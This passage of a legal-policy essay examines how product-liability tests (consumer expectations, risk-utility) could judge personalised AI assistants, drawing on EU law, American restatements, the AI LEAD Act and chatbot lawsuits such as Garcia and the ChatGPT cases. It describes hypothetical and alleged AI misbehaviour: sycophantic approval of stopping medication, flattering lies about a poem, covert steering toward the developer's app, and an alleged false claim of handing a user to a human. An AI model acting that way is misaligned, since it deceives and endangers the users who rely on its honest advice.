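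Luzak makes a legal argument about the 1985 directive and did not measure anyone's expectations. She doesn't predict that products will become less safe, and better information may simply make expectations more accurate. She also cites a study of wine labels in which most of the people who scanned the codes for more information were already interested in wine. An assistant's users don't need to scan anything, because every answer gives them some idea of what to expect from the next. The premise is therefore more plausible for assistants than for labels, but it needs testing. The experiments on sycophancy measured how models respond to users, not how users' expectations change.

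#### Fixing expectations at the outset

One reply is to judge the assistant by what people expected when they first got it. British law does something similar. According to 2TG's *A Practical Guide to the Consumer Protection Act* (2022), written by British barristers, courts assess what people were entitled to expect when the producer supplied the product, but can use later discoveries about the product to decide whether it met that standard.

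A fixed standard would catch the fall from 99 safe answers to 75. But if each user's standard is set on the day they join, someone who joins in the second year starts with lower expectations than someone who joined in the first. A single date for the whole product would avoid this, but it would hold a much improved assistant to an outdated standard. It would be better to let the baseline rise as assistants improve, and to let it fall only if the developer can give a good reason, which can't be that users have got used to worse behaviour.

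#### Using an outside group

Another reply is to ask people who do not use the assistant. Their expectations are independent of it, at least until they hear about it from friends or start using a similar product. If assistants become almost universal, few real outsiders will remain, and the public's expectations may shift in the way Luzak describes.

People's expectations of pharmacists and doctors are likely to change more slowly, so human professionals provide a steadier comparison. They are a good guide for C's question but less helpful for problems specific to AI, such as how much an old memory entry should influence a new answer.

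#### Asking what people are entitled to expect

The European wording avoids the problem more completely because it makes the second premise false. If a court asks what people are *entitled* to expect, it compares the assistant with a norm rather than with their actual beliefs. People may still be entitled to honest medical advice even if they have grown used to flattery.

A developer may still have some influence over the norm through what it discloses. Luzak thinks courts would probably imagine an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" and assume that this person had read everything the company disclosed. Most real consumers read very little of it. Recital 31 limits what warnings can excuse, but disclosures remain part of the product's presentation and could lower the standard in less obvious cases.

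The word "entitled" also leaves open how much safety people are entitled to. Luzak would rely on official safety standards and, where none exist, on experts appointed by the court. Another option is to compare a product's risks with its benefits, but the European Law Institute reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Directive permits this. Both options avoid the circularity by using a standard that does not come from expectations. Using such a standard makes little difference in cases like C's, where almost everyone would agree about what he is entitled to, but it matters more in deciding what rate of errors a developer may allow.

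### When the user asks for agreement

C's instruction might change the baseline, in which case an answer that would be faulty for other users is sound for him. It might instead waive his protection, in which case the answer is still faulty but he has no right to complain. It might also have neither effect.

The instruction does change the baseline for many questions. If C has decided to paint his kitchen dark green, he is entitled to warm support, and an assistant that lists the drawbacks has ignored a harmless request. When the assistant discusses medication, C may also reasonably expect a friendlier tone than A gets, and no lecture.

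C's request for support does not justify the supportive answer, even if the assistant takes it literally. C asked the assistant to support his decisions, but when he asked whether to stop, he had not yet made one. A friend who had promised to support C's decisions could say, "Check with your pharmacist first, and I'll back you whatever you choose," without breaking the promise.

Suppose C had instead said he had already decided to stop. The assistant could respect his decision and still tell him that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, because supporting a decision does not require hiding information about it. Only a more extreme instruction, such as "never mention medical risks", would conflict directly with the warning.

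European law does not let C waive his protection by accepting the developer's terms. There is also a moral objection to treating his instruction as a waiver, because a person who waives a protection ought to know what he is giving up. C may have written the instruction during a conversation about something else, forgotten it and never realised that it would affect medical answers.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between a user's earlier and later requests. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. C's case is easier because Alice knows that fast food is unhealthy, whereas C does not know the answer to his question, so a useful reply serves him better than following an old instruction.

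A request could carry more weight if it were specific and well informed. Someone who has discussed the risks with a doctor and decided to come off a drug might ask the assistant for encouragement and no further warnings. The assistant could reasonably agree, at least until something suggested the plan was going wrong. Even this request covers only the user's own risks, because C cannot accept the danger of a seizure at the wheel on behalf of other drivers.

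### Personalisation within limits

A society could also set limits in advance and let users choose freely within them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, propose three tiers, with no tier allowed to override the one above it:

- *The law* sets the outer limits. No user should be able to personalise a model so that it produces child abuse material or incites genocide.
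- *The organisation* that provides the model sets narrower limits of its own. One developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions.
- *The user* controls everything that remains, such as the style and reading level of the answers.

Kirk and colleagues treat the limits on personalisation as a value choice that somebody has to make. They object that a few developers and often fewer than 100 paid raters have usually made such choices for everyone. They do not claim that a personalised system gives people what they would endorse on reflection.

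For C, however, the proposal could leave the choice with the developer. Unless the law specifically forbids an assistant to approve of stopping medication, the organisation decides whether to allow it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that profit may be one motive for an organisation's limits. They would also give users complete freedom over features that create "few risks to others". Whether the limits should protect C from risks to himself is a separate question.

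Product liability could help fill this gap. The minimum would be what the public is entitled to expect, and the needs of the intended users could raise it. Above that minimum, each user's own requests would determine what counts as a good answer, but they would not excuse a dangerous one. The assistant could give C all the encouragement he wanted, as long as it did not approve of stopping a drug it could not identify.

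*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) takes up the idea of limits, building on Kirk and colleagues' account of the risks and calling for both technical and operational safeguards. It also warns that sophisticated personalisation may mainly benefit people who are good with technology. That would be a problem for any arrangement that relies on users to protect themselves by adjusting their settings.

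*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may change a person's preferences, both in any single step (*δ*ₘₐₓ) and cumulatively (*B*). The same idea could apply to a gradual decline in safety. In the example of the assistant that gets slightly worse each month, the decline would never exceed a monthly limit of one answer in 100, but it would exceed a cumulative limit of five in the seventh month, when the total reaches six.

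Such a limit needs a baseline for measuring change, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A teenager's preferences may change a great deal in a year without any influence from an assistant, so a limit that suits a 50-year-old could lead to normal changes from growing up being wrongly attributed to the system.

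## The risk-utility test

Ordinary users have no settled view on how many dangerous answers in a thousand would make an assistant defective. The risk-utility test offers a way to decide by comparing the assistant with a safer version of itself. If the developer could have prevented some of the dangerous answers at a cost lower than the harm they cause, the assistant gives too many of them.

### The rule and the sum behind it

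The best-known wording of the test is in section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement, published in 1998. Under it, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person has to prove that the alternative was feasible. According to an official note to the section, consumers' expectations are not a separate standard for judging designs.

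Many courts also use seven factors that the American law professor John Wade set out in 1973. The table applies them to an assistant's memory.

| Wade's factor | Question about an assistant's memory |
|---|---|
| The product's usefulness to the user and the public | How much better are the answers when the assistant remembers people? |
| The likelihood and seriousness of injury | How often does a memory make advice dangerous, and how badly do people get hurt? |
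| Safer products that meet the same need | Would a rival assistant do, or this one with memory switched off? |
| The maker's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product | Could the developer use memory differently and keep most of the benefit? |
| The user's ability to avoid the danger by taking care | Can users see which entries affected an answer? |
| The user's likely awareness of the danger | Do users know that memory can change the advice as well as the tone? |
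| The maker's ability to spread the loss through prices or insurance | Could a slightly higher subscription pay for the injuries? |

Wade's list does not weight its factors, so two judges can agree on every factor and still reach different verdicts. FindLaw's *Pretrial Determinations Of Product Safety* quotes a Pennsylvania court's 1988 description of the judge's role as "a combination social philosopher and risk-utility analyst".

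Section 2(b) concentrates on a single comparison. Keating, in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?*, traces it to the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 for deciding whether somebody had been careless. Under that formula, people are careless if they omit a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For a product, suppose that a safer design costs each of *N* users an amount *c*. It lowers the risk of a loss *L* from *p* to *q* for the *n* users who are exposed to that risk. The original design is defective if

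*N* × *c* < *n* × (*p* − *q*) × *L*

The cost *c* includes anything that makes the product less useful or less pleasant, as well as the price of the engineering.

### Foresight or hindsight

A restatement is supposed to summarise existing law, and Keating argues that the Third Restatement took sides in a dispute while claiming to report a consensus. In 1995 the law professor Frank Vandall counted the states' positions and found that most did not require an alternative design. In 2017 Nevada's Supreme Court could cite only eight states that used the risk-utility test alone. But Aaron Twerski, who helped to write the Third Restatement, argued in 2020 that courts were converging on its rule.

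Part of the dispute is about whether to count risks that a company could not have foreseen. Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement covers only foreseeable risks, so courts applying it judge a design by the knowledge available at the time of sale. Keating gives the example of latex gloves that cause disabling allergic reactions in health workers. If nobody could have foreseen the allergy when they were sold, the gloves pass this test but fail the consumer-expectations test. In *Barker*, by contrast, the Supreme Court of California told juries to weigh risks and benefits with hindsight.

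Hindsight is the better choice for anyone using the test to define misaligned behaviour, because the limit to foreseeable risks is meant for deciding blame. Suppose an evaluator discovers today that a memory feature makes medical advice worse for people in mourning. The feature has done so since the first day, so the evaluator should count it as a fault whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

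### The alternative is another adaptation policy

For a bicycle with weak brakes, the alternative design is a stronger brake. For user B's assistant, it is a different set of rules for turning a history into an answer. There are several candidates:

- The system could let B's liking for encouragement affect its wording but not whether it agrees with B.
- Before a medical answer, it could look for memories that might make a bad idea seem reasonable and remind the model not to use them that way.
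- It could stop saving preferences that it has inferred from a single remark.
- It could ignore memory altogether when the question is medical.

Switching memory off is the easiest of these to build, but it would discard the record of B's psychiatric crisis, which a careful adviser would want to know about. An alternative design has to preserve most of what makes the original useful, so this one is rarely convincing.

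Describing a better policy does not show that anyone could have built it. The most direct evidence would come from running both policies on the same model, in four steps:

1. Give both versions the same questions and the same set of histories, and repeat each question, because chance affects the answers.
2. Count the dangerous answers from each version.
3. Measure what users lose under the safer policy, such as relevant facts that the assistant no longer recalls.
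4. Check that the safer policy has not made answers worse for other kinds of user.

The resulting rates are estimates from a sample, so a small difference between the policies may be due to chance. A rival company's assistant is weaker evidence because it runs on different weights, so its better answers may have nothing to do with memory.

Some of the research on sycophancy bears on feasibility. Kelley and Riedl's results suggest that a system can adapt its tone without changing its judgement, at least for some tasks. The reminder that Guo and colleagues tested is almost the same as the second policy on the list. It reduced harmful answers, but made ordinary personalisation somewhat worse in one of their three memory systems. A developer using that system could argue that the alternative was not reasonable for its product. Developers using the other two would find that harder to argue.

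### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An assistant has 1,000,000 users, some of whom are vulnerable in the way B is. Under the original policy, each vulnerable user has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of suffering a harm worth $500,000. A safer policy would reduce this chance to 1 in 5,000 but make the assistant a little less helpful, a loss worth $2 a year to each user.

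The safer policy cuts each vulnerable user's expected loss from $500 a year to $100. If 20,000 users are vulnerable, it prevents $8 million of harm a year and costs $2 million, so the original policy is defective.

Now suppose only 2,000 users are vulnerable. The safer policy still costs $2 million but prevents only $0.8 million of harm. The original policy therefore passes the test, even though each vulnerable user faces the same risk as before. The result changes at 5,000 vulnerable users, or 0.5% of all users.

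The developer could instead apply the safer policy only to users who seem vulnerable, using a *detector*, a program that reads each user's history and flags those users. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the 2,000 vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It then flags 1,600 people correctly and 49,900 by mistake. At $2 per flagged user, the safer policy costs $103,000 and prevents $640,000 of harm.

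| Safer policy applies to | Vulnerable users | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Is the original defective by comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,000 | $2,000,000 | $8,000,000 | Yes |
| Everyone | 2,000 | $2,000,000 | $800,000 | No |
| Flagged users | 2,000 | $103,000 | $640,000 | Yes |

The last two rows have the same number of vulnerable users and the same risk to each, and differ only in the available alternative. A carmaker cannot fit better brakes only to the cars that will need them, so it has to spread the cost of a safer design over every buyer. The developer of a personalised system can target precautions at particular users at little expense, because it can vary the system's behaviour from user to user. A developer that adapts its assistant to please people will therefore struggle to argue that it would be impractical to do the same for their safety.

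#### The cost of privacy and mistakes

The $103,000 figure is too low because it leaves out the harm the detector does. To find 2,000 vulnerable users, it has to examine the histories of all 1,000,000 and draw conclusions about their mental health. Many would object, and a list of people who seem fragile could harm them if it leaked or if someone used it for advertising. Without counting these harms, the targeted policy is worth $537,000 a year. If the average user would pay more than about 54 cents a year to avoid the examination, the harms outweigh that benefit.

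About 97% of the people flagged are not vulnerable, because even a small error rate produces many errors in a very large group. Those wrongly flagged might notice that the assistant has become oddly cautious with them, or feel insulted if they learn why. Setting privacy aside, the policy is still worthwhile if each of them loses less than about $10.76 a year on top of the $2.

The detector also misses 400 vulnerable users, who are unlikely to be a random selection. User C's history contains nothing about his health, so a detector that relies on signs of illness would miss him. It would also miss people who write in a language it handles badly.

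A developer can avoid much of this by targeting questions instead of people. Suppose all the harm comes from medical questions, and applying the safer policy only to those questions costs each user 10 cents a year. The policy then costs $100,000 in total and prevents the full $800,000 of harm, and nobody has to classify users by their mental health. This works only if the dangerous questions are easy to recognise. A user in crisis might ask an innocent-looking question about train times, and only the user's history would reveal the danger.

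### Acceptable failure rates

No AI system answers every question safely, so courts will have to decide how often one may fail before it is defective. One option is to judge a system's average performance instead of each failure, partly because AI systems and people make different mistakes. A program that reads medical scans may raise more false alarms than a doctor but miss fewer illnesses. Anyone who looked only at the false alarms would reject the program, even though it could be better overall.

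Under the risk-utility test, no single rate is acceptable for every system. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high if a cheap change would reduce it to 1 in 5,000, but it may be tolerable if the only remedy is to withdraw a useful product. If no feasible alternative exists, a product is ordinarily not defective under section 2(b), however dangerous it is. Regulators might then have to forbid that use of the system until somebody finds a safer design.

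Averages are also misleading for personalised systems. In the example with 2,000 vulnerable users, the original policy causes about two serious harms a year among 1,000,000 people. The overall rate is low, at 1 in 500,000, but a vulnerable user's risk is 500 times that. An evaluator should therefore report the rate for each group of users with similar histories as well as the overall rate.

European law has a precedent for judging a product by its group. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The EU's Court of Justice held that devices from a group with a significantly higher failure rate than normal could count as defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Assistants with histories like B's could form a similar group, but someone would first have to decide which histories are alike, whereas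 pacemakers can be grouped by serial number.

### Objections to weighing

#### The total can hide a small group

B could reasonably ask why the safety of B's assistant should depend on how many strangers have also had a crisis. A detector reduces this problem but does not remove it. With 20,000 vulnerable users, the same detector would miss 4,000. Extending the safer policy from flagged users to everyone would cost another $1.87 million but prevent only another $1.6 million of harm, so by this arithmetic the developer should leave those 4,000 people at the higher risk.

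An evaluator could compare effects on individuals instead of totals. The safer policy saves each vulnerable user $400 a year and costs nobody more than $2, so it comes out ahead however few vulnerable users there are. Taken literally, though, this method would have 1,000,000 people give up a combined $2 million a year to protect one person from a 1 in 1,000 risk. It is more practical to set a ceiling on the yearly risk to any identifiable group, say 1 in 2,000, and weigh costs against benefits only below it. Somebody has to choose that ceiling, because the weighing cannot determine it.

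Another reply is to compensate the people who are hurt even when the design was justified. Keating defends this approach, called *enterprise liability*, as fair because everyone who benefits from a product should share the cost of its accidents, which otherwise falls on whoever is unlucky. In the example with 2,000 vulnerable users, full compensation would cost about $1 million a year, or $1 for each of the assistant's users. This would treat the two people who are harmed fairly, but it wouldn't improve the assistant's advice to them.

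#### The benefits are hard to measure

According to Hylton (2013), product liability law mostly deals with products whose usefulness people can see but whose risks, compared with safer alternatives, they cannot see. This describes an open-ended assistant's risks better than its usefulness. One person uses it to write invoices and another to feel less lonely, and nobody has a reliable way to add these benefits together. The $2 in the example would be very difficult to estimate in practice.

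However, the test requires only the difference in value between two policies, not the assistant's total value. A developer can show people unlabelled answers from both versions and ask which they prefer. The verdict may also hold even if the estimate is far off. With the detector and 2,000 vulnerable users, the safer policy is worth adopting as long as it costs each flagged user less than about $12.43 a year, more than six times the assumed figure.

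Flattery is a harder problem because, if users prefer the original policy for telling them they are right, they will rate the fault as a benefit. An evaluator could explain which answers were accurate and then ask users to rate again, or could exclude the pleasure of false praise from the benefits. Excluding it requires a judgement about what people ought to value, and the test provides no basis for that judgement.

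#### The developer has the evidence

To prove that another adaptation policy was feasible, B would need to test it on the developer's model and memory system. Outsiders can rarely do this, as Jain and colleagues found with commercial memory features. The developer also has a reason not to test safer policies, because if it tests one and rejects it, the results become evidence that an alternative existed.

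One remedy is to shift the burden of proof, as in *Barker*. In the European Union, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can instead ask the court to order disclosure, although the court must consider the company's trade secrets. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty, for example because the technology is complex, the court must presume a defect as long as the claimant shows that one is likely. The company can rebut the presumption.

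These rules help parties in court but not an evaluator who has no lawsuit. Without access to both policies, an evaluator can measure how often an assistant gives dangerous answers but can only guess at the burden of preventing them.

#### Some wrongs are not costs

Suppose C asks the assistant for support and shows it a poem he has written, and the assistant therefore lies to him about how good the poem is. He is pleased, shows the poem to nobody and comes to no harm. Under the risk-utility test, the lie counts as a small benefit. Many people would say that the assistant wronged him anyway, because he relied on it for an honest opinion.

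A better reply to the objection than pricing deception as a harm, as an economist might, is to forbid some behaviour before any weighing begins, as product safety laws often do. If deception had a price, a large enough benefit to other users could justify the lie, and the objection is that no such benefit could. The evaluator would still need a separate argument for which behaviour to forbid. The consumer-expectations test can supply part of that argument, since people can clearly count on not being lied to.

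### The European dispute

In the European Union, it is unclear whether courts may weigh costs and benefits at all. The Directive's definition of a defect neither mentions this nor rules it out, and the 1985 directive had the same gap. *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product* (Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues) compares thirteen European legal systems under the older directive and collects the arguments on each side.

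Opponents of the test point out that the law refers to the safety people are entitled to expect, not to what safety costs. They also argue that weighing risk against utility brings back the question of whether the company behaved reasonably, although European product liability is supposed to apply without fault. If a company can escape liability by showing that its product's benefits were large enough, the court has in effect added a defence to a list that lawmakers meant to be complete.

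Supporters reply that judges can hardly assess a design without considering such things, and that weighing them helps to decide which risks society should accept. Both sides cite medicines, because regulators compare a drug's risks with its benefits before approving it. Some lawyers see this as a reason for courts to do the same, while others see it as a reason not to repeat the comparison.

National courts differ on the risk-utility test. Wagner (2024) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice uses it for designs and that the English High Court leaned towards it before Brexit, while France's highest civil court has refused to weigh risks and benefits for medicines. Austrian lawyers mostly reject the test, according to Santos Silva and colleagues. Yet in a 2010 case about unavoidable risks, the Austrian Supreme Court considered a product's benefits when deciding whether a company could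 sell it at all.

Wagner thinks some weighing is unavoidable. Nobody is entitled to the greatest safety that is technically possible, because many products would then be unaffordable or unusable. A court therefore has to choose a lower level, and to do so sensibly it must consider what each precaution costs and how much risk it removes. This argument is convincing for designs, where there is no flawless unit to compare the product with. But only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

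Even if the Court allows risks to be weighed against benefits, it may not choose the American version of the test, which compares a design with a safer alternative. Santos Silva and colleagues doubt that this comparison fits the Directive's aim of dividing risks fairly between companies and injured people. Most of them find it more acceptable to compare a product's overall benefits with its overall risks.

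The choice would matter greatly for a personalised assistant. Suppose the assistant in the invented example is worth $50 a year to each of its 1,000,000 users, or $50 million in total. With 20,000 vulnerable users, the original policy causes $10 million of harm. The assistant easily passes the overall comparison, even though a $2 million change would have prevented $8 million of that harm. An overall comparison can identify products that should not exist, but it gives the developer of a useful product little reason to improve it.

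Santos Silva and colleagues also suggest that the public may have to tolerate some unavoidable risk from medicines but could reasonably expect complete safety from products that exist only for pleasure. An assistant can write a limerick and discuss a prescription in the same conversation, so a court that followed this suggestion would have to classify each use separately.

Under the Directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one is or becomes available. B could still use a rival's safer memory system as evidence of what was possible, but would also have to explain why people were entitled to that level of safety.

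### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would apply a test very close to section 2(b) to AI systems nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, noting that parents can sue the car's maker if it injures their child.

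The bill is not law. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still lists it as introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a narrower bill on liability for hacking by AI agents.

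Under the AI LEAD Act, a person who alleges a design defect would have to prove that, when the developer sold or distributed the system, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks. They would not have to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". This exception would help with dangers that no known policy can remove. A court could also infer a defect from the circumstances if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from other causes.

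The bill defines "design" broadly to include the choice of training data, fine-tuning and testing, as well as unexpected behaviour that results from the usual development process. A developer therefore could not easily argue that nobody designed its model's weights. The definition doesn't mention memory, but it covers a system's "intended or known material characteristics", which would almost certainly include a memory feature that the developer built and advertised.

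The list of harms is also longer than in Europe, and includes financial loss, damage to reputation, emotional distress, and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Some kinds of manipulation that fall outside the Directive could therefore count in the risk-utility test, though a jury would have to decide how much weight to give them.

One provision of the bill may undermine the rest. It makes developers liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people, even if they took all possible care, and its wording closely follows section 402A of the Second Restatement. The bill does not define a defective condition for that purpose, and its requirement to prove an alternative design refers to claims that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the bill became law, B's lawyers could argue that they did not need to prove an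 alternative adaptation policy, and the courts would have to resolve within a single statute the conflict Keating describes between the two restatements.

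## The two tests applied to real and invented cases

People who say that a chatbot harmed them are asking American courts to apply both tests. No court appears to have chosen between the tests in a published ruling on a personalised chatbot. One of the first chatbot cases settled before a court had to choose, and the jury in a prominent trial about social media applied neither test.

### Design and content in the Garcia case

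Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app for chatting with AI characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. The judge took these allegations as true in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), as the rules require when a defendant asks for an early dismissal. She made no findings about what happened.

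The defendants argued that product liability did not apply to the app because it was a service. Courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products, so Garcia could not base a product claim on the characters' remarks about suicide. But the judge treated the app as a product for her complaints about its design, which were that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

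Personalisation makes this line hard to draw. Suppose user B sued under the same rule. The assistant's statement that it is fine to stop the medication is content, while the policy that let a liking for encouragement change medical advice is part of the design. B could challenge the policy, but the main evidence against it would be what the assistant wrote. Sycophancy raises the same difficulty, because users encounter it only as words. A missing age check is simpler, since a court can assess it without reading any conversations.

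The judge let the product claims continue without choosing a test for design defects. The case later settled, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

### Memory and sycophancy in the ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Other families and users later sued too. A San Francisco County Superior Court judge grouped 12 of the cases, including *Raine*, so that one judge could manage them (*Order Re*, 2026). The group is called Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431.

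The plaintiffs who asked for this allege that OpenAI designed several features of ChatGPT to make users dependent on it, including "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". No court has found either allegation to be true.

At least one of the complaints uses both tests. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. They also allege that its risks outweighed its benefits because safer designs were feasible, such as one that ends conversations about self-harm. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reports a further allegation that ChatGPT told their son it was handing the conversation to a human when no human was there.

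If the parents can prove the false handoff, the consumer-expectations test suits that claim well. Jurors need no expert to tell them what a person in danger would expect after reading such a message. The claims about memory and sycophancy fit the risk-utility test better, because most people find memory useful and a jury would need evidence of what they would lose under a more cautious policy.

The plaintiffs told the court that their cases involve the same version of ChatGPT, which ran on the model GPT-4o. But if memory is part of the defect, each user had a different version in the sense that matters to their claims. The plaintiffs can hold both positions if they are targeting the model or the adaptation policy, which all of them shared. They would then need to show more than a collection of terrible conversations. The decision to group the cases did not settle whether the plaintiffs all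 used the same version. California courts have also grouped claims about cars that each had a different repair history.

The proceeding has grown quickly. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen lawsuits in July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more from October, whose lawyers expect them to join the proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on the same day, mainly alleging that it had made unfounded claims about safety. A false claim of safety is evidence of what a company led consumers to expect, though it is not itself a design defect.

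KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families' cases were still before the San Francisco court. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on which test applies.

### What the K.G.M. jury decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to K.G.M. after finding that the design of Instagram and YouTube had contributed to her mental health problems. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports that half of this was compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%. The other half was punitive damages, because the jury found that the companies had acted with malice. Both platforms choose what to show each user, so the case is a useful comparison even though neither is a chatbot.

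The jurors answered seven questions about each company, listed in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Two were about negligence in designing or operating the platform, and five were about a negligent failure to warn. The jury answered yes to all seven for both companies, but none of the questions was about whether the platforms were less safe than consumers expect or whether their risks outweighed their benefits.

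Some of the jury's questions resembled the two tests. The jurors had to decide whether users would fail to realise the danger, which overlaps with asking what users expect. Judging whether a designer was negligent can also involve comparing precautions with risks, as in the Hand formula. But negligence concerns the company's conduct, while both design tests concern the product.

The court dismissed K.G.M.'s product liability claims before trial, so they never reached the jury. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the court considered social media platforms to be services, partly because they are intangible. The court also rejected both tests, reasoning that everyone uses social media differently.

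That second reason is a serious objection to using the tests for personalised assistants. SCOCAblog replies that users see different content, but the same algorithm selects it for all of them. A court can therefore judge the algorithm. This is in effect an argument for judging the adaptation policy. It is a good argument where the court weighs risks and benefits, because anyone with the data can add up a single policy's effects on very different people.

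The reply is weaker for the consumer-expectations test. Plausibly, no user expects a social media platform to cause addiction. But for less extreme results, a grandmother, a business and a child may have different expectations even though they use the same algorithm.

Other courts have been more willing to apply product liability, so the law on this point is unsettled even within California. In a case about Snapchat, another Los Angeles judge called the choice between a product and a service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims go ahead. A federal court in California decided to examine each feature of a platform separately.

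### What the companies argue

OpenAI takes the same position as the social media companies. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the San Francisco court agrees, neither design test will apply, and the plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence and their other claims.

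#### Free speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, gives users a right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which courts protect as speech, but had not explained why words put together by a language model express anything.

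She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court. Barrett suggested that an algorithm may have less protection if it simply shows each user whatever it predicts they will like, because no person has chosen a message. On that reasoning, heavy personalisation would weaken a developer's claim to be expressing its own views, but not necessarily the users' claim, since people may value an answer more because it suits them.

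On its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the American free-speech group FIRE criticises the judge's analysis as cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. If higher courts agree, plaintiffs may have to focus on features such as age checks, and courts might be largely unable to apply either test to the way memory changes an answer.

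#### Users' conduct and foreseeable harm

The defendants in *Garcia* also argued that they had no duty to stop Sewell from harming himself. Florida law does not usually impose that duty on a company that never had custody of the person. The judge nevertheless found that Garcia had alleged enough to support a duty, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The defendants also objected that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's use of technology or habitually read warnings, but the judge knew of no rule requiring her to allege this.

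In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Her lawyers have also argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

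Memory makes it harder for a developer to call a user's conduct unforeseeable. If an assistant has saved a note about B's psychiatric crisis, the developer can hardly say that its system had no sign of one. It can say that no employee read the note, which would be a good answer to a claim that somebody should have stepped in. That answer is poor against a claim about design, because the developer could foresee from the start that some users would have a crisis and that the assistant would record it.

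#### Alternative designs

A plaintiff who relies on a safer alternative may have trouble showing what the developer should have changed. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a generative AI system chooses one word over another. No engineer wrote a specific line of code that produced the harmful answer, so there may be none to correct.

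This doesn't rule out proof of an alternative. A carmaker can show that one tyre grips better than another without explaining every detail of friction, and two adaptation policies can be compared in the same way. Plaintiffs may get the access they need for this comparison through *discovery*, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side has to hand over evidence.

The American Law Institute has been drafting principles on civil liability for AI since 2024, and these may eventually provide guidance. They are recommendations, so they would not bind a court.

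### Four invented cases

Real lawsuits combine many facts, which makes it hard to see why the tests disagree. Each of these invented cases isolates one reason. The consumer-expectations test uses the expectations of an ordinary user, and the risk-utility test compares the assistant with a feasible safer policy.

A man tells his assistant to agree with everything he says and never argue the other side. A week later he describes his plan to put all his savings into one small company. The assistant calls the plan bold and well reasoned. The company fails, and he loses his savings.

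*The astronomer.* A woman with no history of mental illness has a long, friendly conversation with her assistant about the stars, and it sets off a psychotic episode. This happens to about two of the assistant's 20 million users each year. Researchers have tried every policy they can think of, and none reduces the number.

*The shopper.* An assistant recommends its developer's own budgeting app more often than a neutral adviser would, and picks reasons that will appeal to each user. It doesn't disclose this. The app is as good as its rivals and costs the same, so nobody loses anything measurable.

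*The pedestrian.* An assistant remembers that a cyclist is nervous in traffic, so it sends him along a busy path open to both cyclists and pedestrians. He feels much safer. One morning he knocks down an elderly man who has never used the assistant.

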